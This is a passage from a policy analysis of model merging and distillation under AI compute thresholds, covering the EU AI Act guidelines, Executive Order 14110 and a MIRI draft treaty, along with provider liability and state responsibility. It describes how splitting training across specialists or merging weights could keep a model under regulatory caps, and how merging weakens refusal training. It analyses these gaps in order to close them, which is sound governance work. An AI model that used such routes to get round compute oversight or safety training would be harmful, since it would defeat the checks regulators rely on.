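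The last two rows matter most to a rule-maker. The two models in those rows are equally good, since repeated tests of one model can differ by 0.1 on average. But a count based on weights would include five specialists for one model and only one for the other. Starting distillation from the base model would remove all five from the count, but the developer would need more training, since after 200 updates the distilled base model was only about as good as the merge had been before distillation.

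The European Commission's exclusion of distillation teachers creates this difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how much could depend on it. The model has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the European threshold of 10^25. If training the specialists took another tenth as much compute, counting it would bring the total to 1.07 × 10^25. This is only an illustration, because the estimate is rough, the tenth is an assumption, and the student's own later training also counts and might push the total over the threshold even without the specialists.

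A developer could stay under the MIRI draft's post-training cap by dividing the work between specialists, because the cap applies to each run separately. DeepSeek says that its post-training budget for V3.2 exceeded 10 per cent of the pre-training cost. If a 10 per cent share applied to a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, post-training would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the cap. Six specialists that divided this evenly would use 5 × 10^22 FLOP each, half the cap.

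A rule that covers only students whose teachers exceed a threshold would miss this case too. Pistillo and Villalobos noted that neither the AI Act nor the American order made clear whether reusing a teacher below the threshold should count. If developers had to declare teachers in a registry, a treaty could add each specialist's own training to the count once. A developer that trained the teachers itself would have the training records.

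### What merging does to safety training

Merging may also weaken the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues raise this concern in the title of their 2024 paper, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (cited in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, 2026). Plain averaging can dilute safety training like any other skill. The five-way Llama merge by Wang and colleagues refused only about half as many harmful requests as its safest parent. Keeping the experts separate can avoid this loss. The model that Morrison and colleagues assembled this way kept nearly all of its safety specialist's performance.

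Losing refusals is different from gaining a hazardous skill. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured both while averaging chat models with the base models they came from. As the base model's share rose, scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base model's level, while scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed. One model's WMDP score stayed between 60 and 62 per cent throughout. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. That argument doesn't cover merged specialists, which might combine skills that no single public model has.

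Several methods try to protect safety training during a merge. SafeMERGE merges only selected layers, while *AlignMerge* (2025) limits how far the merged model may move from a safety specialist. *AlignMerge* reports that plain merging caused a small but important set of failures. Some of the answers were not toxic enough for an automatic filter to block, although other measures showed that the model had moved away from the safety specialist, so regulators who rely on one filter could miss these failures.

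A merged model that refuses more often is not always better. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that the merging methods of the time could not reduce harmful answers without making models refuse harmless requests. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that the arithmetic used to add safety training can also remove it. Testers should therefore measure what a merged model can do when it does not refuse, as well as how often it refuses.

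### Lower thresholds for narrow fields

Small specialists could be dangerous at far less compute than general models, which is a reason to set lower limits for some fields. Executive Order 14110 did this for biology, with a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". In April 2024, Heim knew of one model that seemed to meet the lower threshold and none that met the higher one.

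The order's wording fits merged models badly. Suppose a developer trains a biological model with 9 × 10^22 operations and merges it with a general model trained with 5 × 10^25. Neither original model exceeds its reporting threshold. The merged model's total is about 5.01 × 10^25, which is below 10^26, and the biological model contributes less than 0.2 per cent of it. Even if the biological model had used 2 × 10^23 operations, enough to require reporting, the merged model would exceed neither threshold, because its total would still be below 10^26 and its training data would no longer be primarily biological.

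A treaty could keep a separate count for each sensitive field and add up that field's training across a model's whole lineage. Three biological specialists with 4 × 10^22 operations each would then give their merged model a biological count of 1.2 × 10^23. But general models also learn from specialised data. If 0.5 per cent of a 5 × 10^25 run involved biological sequences, that share would be 2.5 × 10^23, more than the three specialists combined. A field-specific count is therefore better suited to triggering a test than a ban. It would also require developers to record what their training data contained.

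Counting compute separately for each field would still miss a danger that arises from combining two fields if the training in each stays below that field's limit. A regulator could address this by listing pairs of fields and requiring a test for any model that combines a listed pair, however much compute was used. The test would have to use tasks that need both fields, since separate tests would measure only how well the model covers each one.

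Developers can also connect a language model to a biological model without merging their weights, which is useful because the two often have different architectures and vocabularies. The language model can send requests to the biological model and use its outputs. As with a mixture of agents, regulators would then have to test the whole system.

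## Who is responsible for a model built from other parties' weights

Someone has to be legally responsible for a merged model, whether regulators count its compute or test what it can do. Suppose a laboratory in state C downloads two open models, from developers in states A and B, and averages their weights. Both models were built from the same open seed model. Each is under the legal limit, but the merged model exceeds it when the compute the two models share is counted only once. The table gives the compute, in FLOP, for two versions of this case.

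| | European version | Treaty version |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 6 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^23 |
| Further training by each developer | 3 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Each parent in full | 9 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^23 |
| Merged model, once-only count | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^24 |
| Limit | 10^25 | 10^24 |

### The laboratory that merges the models

The European Commission's one-third test compares the compute used for a modification with the compute used for the original model, as a guide to whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If A's model is the original, the test has three possible answers.

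| What counts as the modification | Compute | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| The averaging | about 10^11 operations | practically zero |
| Developer B's training after the seed | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | exactly one third |
| All the training behind B's model | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 100 per cent |

The laboratory is a provider only under the last answer, because only that answer exceeds the test's threshold of one third. A regulator could defend that answer by citing paragraph 121, which counts the compute behind merged weights. But that paragraph concerns a finished model's total compute, while the one-third test refers to compute used for the modification. Developer B used its compute to build its own model, so the wording better supports the view that the laboratory is not a provider.

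The answer can also depend on which parent counts as the original. Suppose two unrelated models took 9 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The modification's compute is 22 per cent of the original's if the larger model counts as the original, and 450 per cent if the smaller one does.

The reasons behind the rule support the regulator's case more than its wording does. The Commission chose a share of the original compute because people typically modify a model by training it on more data, so the compute roughly indicates how much the model has changed. Averaging takes almost no compute, however much it changes the model. The Commission also argues that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification using more than one third of the original compute will change the systemic risk. A provider cannot reasonably foresee the effect of a merge with a stranger's model either. The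 laboratory could therefore still become the provider under the broader test of significant change, but it would have to evaluate the merged model to find out.

If the laboratory isn't the provider, the merged model may not have one, because the other two developers are responsible for their own models and neither made the merged one. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes such uncertainty to the guidelines, which don't clearly define an AI model and so leave it ambiguous whether some modified models are unregulated. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) points out that the AI Act doesn't define the term either.

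If the laboratory is the provider, its ordinary duties are light. A modifier has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data it added. After a plain merge, there is little to document except the parents and their proportions. But if the merged model's total is above 10^25 FLOP, the laboratory also takes on the duties for systemic risk and must notify the Commission within two weeks. One of those duties, protecting the model against theft, would achieve little, since anyone could download the same parents and repeat the merge.

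These duties apply to any laboratory that offers the model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A laboratory that serves only customers outside the EU has no duties under the Act.

### When the laboratory does not know the original compute

If the laboratory cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into training A's model, the substitute cutoff for models without systemic risk applies. This cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, one ninetieth of the actual cutoff of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in the European version.

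A plain merge is below both cutoffs if only the averaging counts. The result can change if the laboratory then trains the merged model further with, say, 5 × 10^22 FLOP. If it knows how much compute A's model took, it can compare the two figures, and its further training is far below the cutoff at less than 1 per cent of the original. If it doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the substitute cutoff applies, and the laboratory exceeds it and ordinarily becomes a provider. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to find out the original figure, which they can look up if the developer has published it.

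### Merges by an original developer or a consortium

The outcome may change if developer A does the merging. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the one-third test applies only to downstream actors, and the original provider's later versions count as the same model. Developer A could therefore average B's weights into its own model and remain responsible for the result as a new version, without any test of how much compute it added. The same average could have no provider if the laboratory in C made it.

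Under paragraph 51, when several organisations develop a model for a consortium that then places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The European Commission decides case by case. An organisation that collects expert models from hospitals and publishes the assembled model would probably be the provider, even if it trained none of the experts.

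A and B did not join a consortium just by publishing weights that someone else later used. If they and the laboratory had agreed on the merge beforehand, the paragraph on consortia might apply, and the Commission would have to decide who coordinated the work. The laboratory would still be responsible if it hired a contractor to do the averaging, because a company that has a model developed on its behalf and places it on the market is the provider. A website that only hosts the weights is not a provider.

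### What the releasing developers can foresee and control

Developers A and B can foresee that someone will merge their models, but they usually can't foresee who will do it or which other models will be included. If A publishes first, only B can test a merge of the two before releasing its own model.

Requiring that test of B would be reasonable, at least for obvious partners such as popular models from the same seed. Making B's release unlawful because a later merge could exceed the limit would be much harsher. In the treaty version, A's model leaves room for only 5 × 10^22 FLOP of additional training from the same seed. B used twice that, so under that rule A's earlier release would have made B's otherwise lawful model illegal to publish.

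Making A's release unlawful after the fact would be even harsher. A would lose its legal protection because of a stranger's decision, possibly years later, and couldn't recall the copies already in circulation. A lawful release should therefore stay lawful unless the developer released the weights as part of a plan to exceed the limit, because in that case it intended the merge.

Regulators could still give releasing developers duties of their own. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* lists options that include vetting people before they may modify a model, monitoring what they do, and revoking access if they break the rules. With open weights, however, a developer can vet only the first person to download a copy, and cannot revoke access. The paper also lists an option that suits open models better, requiring developers to specify when a modification is likely to exceed the model's safety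 buffers. For merging, a developer could publish its model's lineage, training compute and test results, and name the combinations it had tested.

### What a licence can require

Licences give developers of open models limited control over merging. To qualify for the AI Act's exemptions for open models, a developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission interprets modification as the right to alter the model without payment or other restrictions. A developer that banned merging would probably lose those exemptions, including the one that frees foreign developers from having to appoint a representative in the EU.

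The Commission does allow a licence to restrict use in fields where a model would pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate and objective. Developer A could therefore forbid weapons work with its model and try to apply the same term to later versions. Merging is a technique rather than a field of use, so this permission probably doesn't cover a ban on merging.

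A licence may also require credit to the original developer, which would help regulators because the laboratory would have to name both parents. It may require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms. If A and B both set this condition in incompatible licences, nobody could lawfully distribute a merge of their models, even if neither licence mentioned merging.

Enforcing any of these terms depends on the developer finding the violation and going to court. A developer may have little reason to sue a distant laboratory that has caused it no loss. The guidelines also don't settle who pays if the merged model causes harm, because they don't apply to EU liability law.

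### What the three states have promised

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, each state promises not to conduct training runs above the limit and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. In the example using the treaty's figures, States A and B permitted only lawful runs. State C permitted only the averaging of weights, which is not a training run under the draft's definition. No state has broken this promise, although the merged model's total compute is above 10^24 FLOP.

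Article I of the draft is broader, because it forbids states from allowing activities that materially advance toward superintelligence. A state could accuse C of violating it, but the article refers to such activities as described in the agreement, which doesn't mention merging. Under the dispute procedure, C would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to provide clarification.

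The draft's technical body could respond by proposing a new definition. In an emergency, its director-general can also change the compute thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days, but a lower threshold for training runs wouldn't cover averaging.

If the drafters added a promise not to permit anyone to make a model whose once-only count exceeds 10^24 FLOP, C would be the state most clearly in breach. If the laboratory's computer were in a fourth state, that state might also be responsible. Scher and colleagues already take this approach to prohibited research, giving the example of a company that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

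The drafters would also have to specify how hard C must try to prevent such merges. A plain average takes so little computing that C might miss one despite a serious effort. That would break a promise to prevent every such merge, but it might not break a promise to pass a law and enforce it with reasonable care.

### When helping another state counts as a breach

The usual starting point for deciding whether A and B are responsible for helping C break its promise is Article 16 of the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if the helper knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it.

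According to a summary of the official commentary by the Nuhanovic Foundation, which works on access to justice for war victims, a helping state is responsible only if it intends the wrongful act to happen and the act does happen. Its help must contribute significantly to the act but need not be essential. The state is then responsible only for its own assistance, not for the whole breach.

Half of the merged model's weights came from A, so A's contribution is significant. The main obstacle to holding A responsible is its lack of knowledge. A state that lets a company publish a model openly knows that someone might merge it, but it doesn't know of the laboratory in C or its plan. It is also hard to show that A intended a breach.

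Another difficulty is that Article 16 concerns help from one state to another, and here a private developer helped a private laboratory. For Article 16 to apply, State A would have to contribute through its own conduct, for example by publishing the weights through a government institute, and State C would have to commit the wrongful act. That act could be a failure to act, which the International Law Commission includes in its definition.

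The law is less settled on whether Article 16 covers helping private groups. A legal analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, concludes that states that assist armed groups run a high legal risk when those groups violate international law. A laboratory is not an armed group, so the analysis applies to laboratories only by cautious analogy.

The table applies these conditions, assuming that the treaty has the additional promise on merged models.

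| What happened | Is A responsible under Article 16? |
|---|---|
| A private developer in A published the weights, and nobody in A knew of the merge | no |
| A's government sent the weights to C's government in order to help it exceed the limit | very likely |
| A's government learned of the merge afterwards and left the weights online | probably not for the completed merge |
| C never joined the treaty | no, because C broke no promise |

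Past disputes involved more specific help than a public release of weights, which gives the same help to everybody. Moynihan (2016), in a paper for the think tank Chatham House, mentions states that opened their airspace for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and states that assisted American drone strikes. A government that opens its airspace for a military operation usually knows whose operation it is.

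In the case in the last row of the table, Article 16 does not stop A from helping a laboratory in a state that never joined, however much A knows. A treaty would need its own ban on such help. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, forbids nuclear-weapon states to help or encourage others to make nuclear weapons. The MIRI draft restricts sales of AI chips to non-members but has no similar restriction on model weights.

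### Weights from before the agreement or from non-members

Under Article 13 of the International Law Commission's rules, a state breaches an obligation only if the obligation binds it when the act occurs. Releasing weights before the treaty is in force therefore does not breach it, even if a laboratory merges them years later. The merge would be a new act, which the treaty could regulate.

MIRI's proposed agreement would let people keep using models that predate it and train them further up to the post-training cap, but it doesn't mention merging without training. If merging counts as use, a laboratory may merge as many old models as it likes. There is some logic to counting it as use, because anyone could run the same models side by side as an ensemble. MIRI's practical reason for allowing continued use also applies to merging, since nobody can stop people from working with weights they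 already have.

But the cap applies to each run separately, so ten developers could each train a copy of the same old model up to the cap, and a laboratory could then average the copies. If the treaty treated the merge as a modification and added up all training since the treaty took effect, the cap would cover this case. It would still allow a merge of two old models that nobody had trained since then.

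Under the EU's transitional rule, a laboratory that merges two models could have to comply before the original developers do. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a laboratory merges two such models in late 2026 and becomes the provider of a new one, its duties begin immediately. It might have to assess the merged model's risks before either original developer has to supply any documentation.

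Developers in non-member states can continue training large models after the treaty takes effect. If members could use and merge these models as freely as those that predate the treaty, a developer could move its training to a non-member state and bring the weights back. To prevent this, the treaty could admit only non-member weights that were public on its starting date, as recorded in a registry. Each member state would then be responsible for imports of later weights into its territory, even though the non-member had not violated any commitment.

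### Placing responsibility on the merger, the releaser or both

The laboratory that merges the models is the natural party to hold responsible, because it chooses the parent models, can still decide not to merge them, and can test the result before anyone uses it. But it may be anonymous, poor or based in a non-member state. The draft's stronger enforcement measures include seizing clusters of AI chips and sabotaging AI development. These would not help much against the laboratory, because a plain merge needs no cluster and copies of the merged weights could already be elsewhere.

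Developers who release large models are fewer and easier to find than the people who merge them, and they have the compute records. The vetoed California bill would have required the developer of a covered model to take reasonable care over its derivatives. But if developers were held responsible for every later merge, they could protect themselves only by not releasing weights. That would in effect ban open models, and a treaty meant to ban them should do so explicitly.

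| In the case above | Merger responsible | Releasers responsible | Duties divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in C | counts, reports and tests the merged model | no duties | counts, reports and tests the merged model |
| Developers A and B | no duties | answer for any merge that exceeds the limit | publish lineage and compute, and test likely merges before release |
| Main weakness | the laboratory may be out of reach | developers cannot control strangers | three sets of records to check |

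Dividing the duties is fairest because each party answers for something it can do. A would be responsible for the error if it published a false compute figure and the laboratory relied on it, while the laboratory would be responsible if it ignored a correct figure. A developer who knowingly helped with an unlawful merge would share responsibility for it, much as a state does under Article 16.

The laboratory's duties should begin only near the compute limit, to spare hobbyists who merge small models. An anonymous person could still merge A's and B's models and upload the result. If both developers had met their obligations, there might be nobody to hold responsible. A treaty could require hosting sites to remove the merged model once a regulator notified them, though people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.
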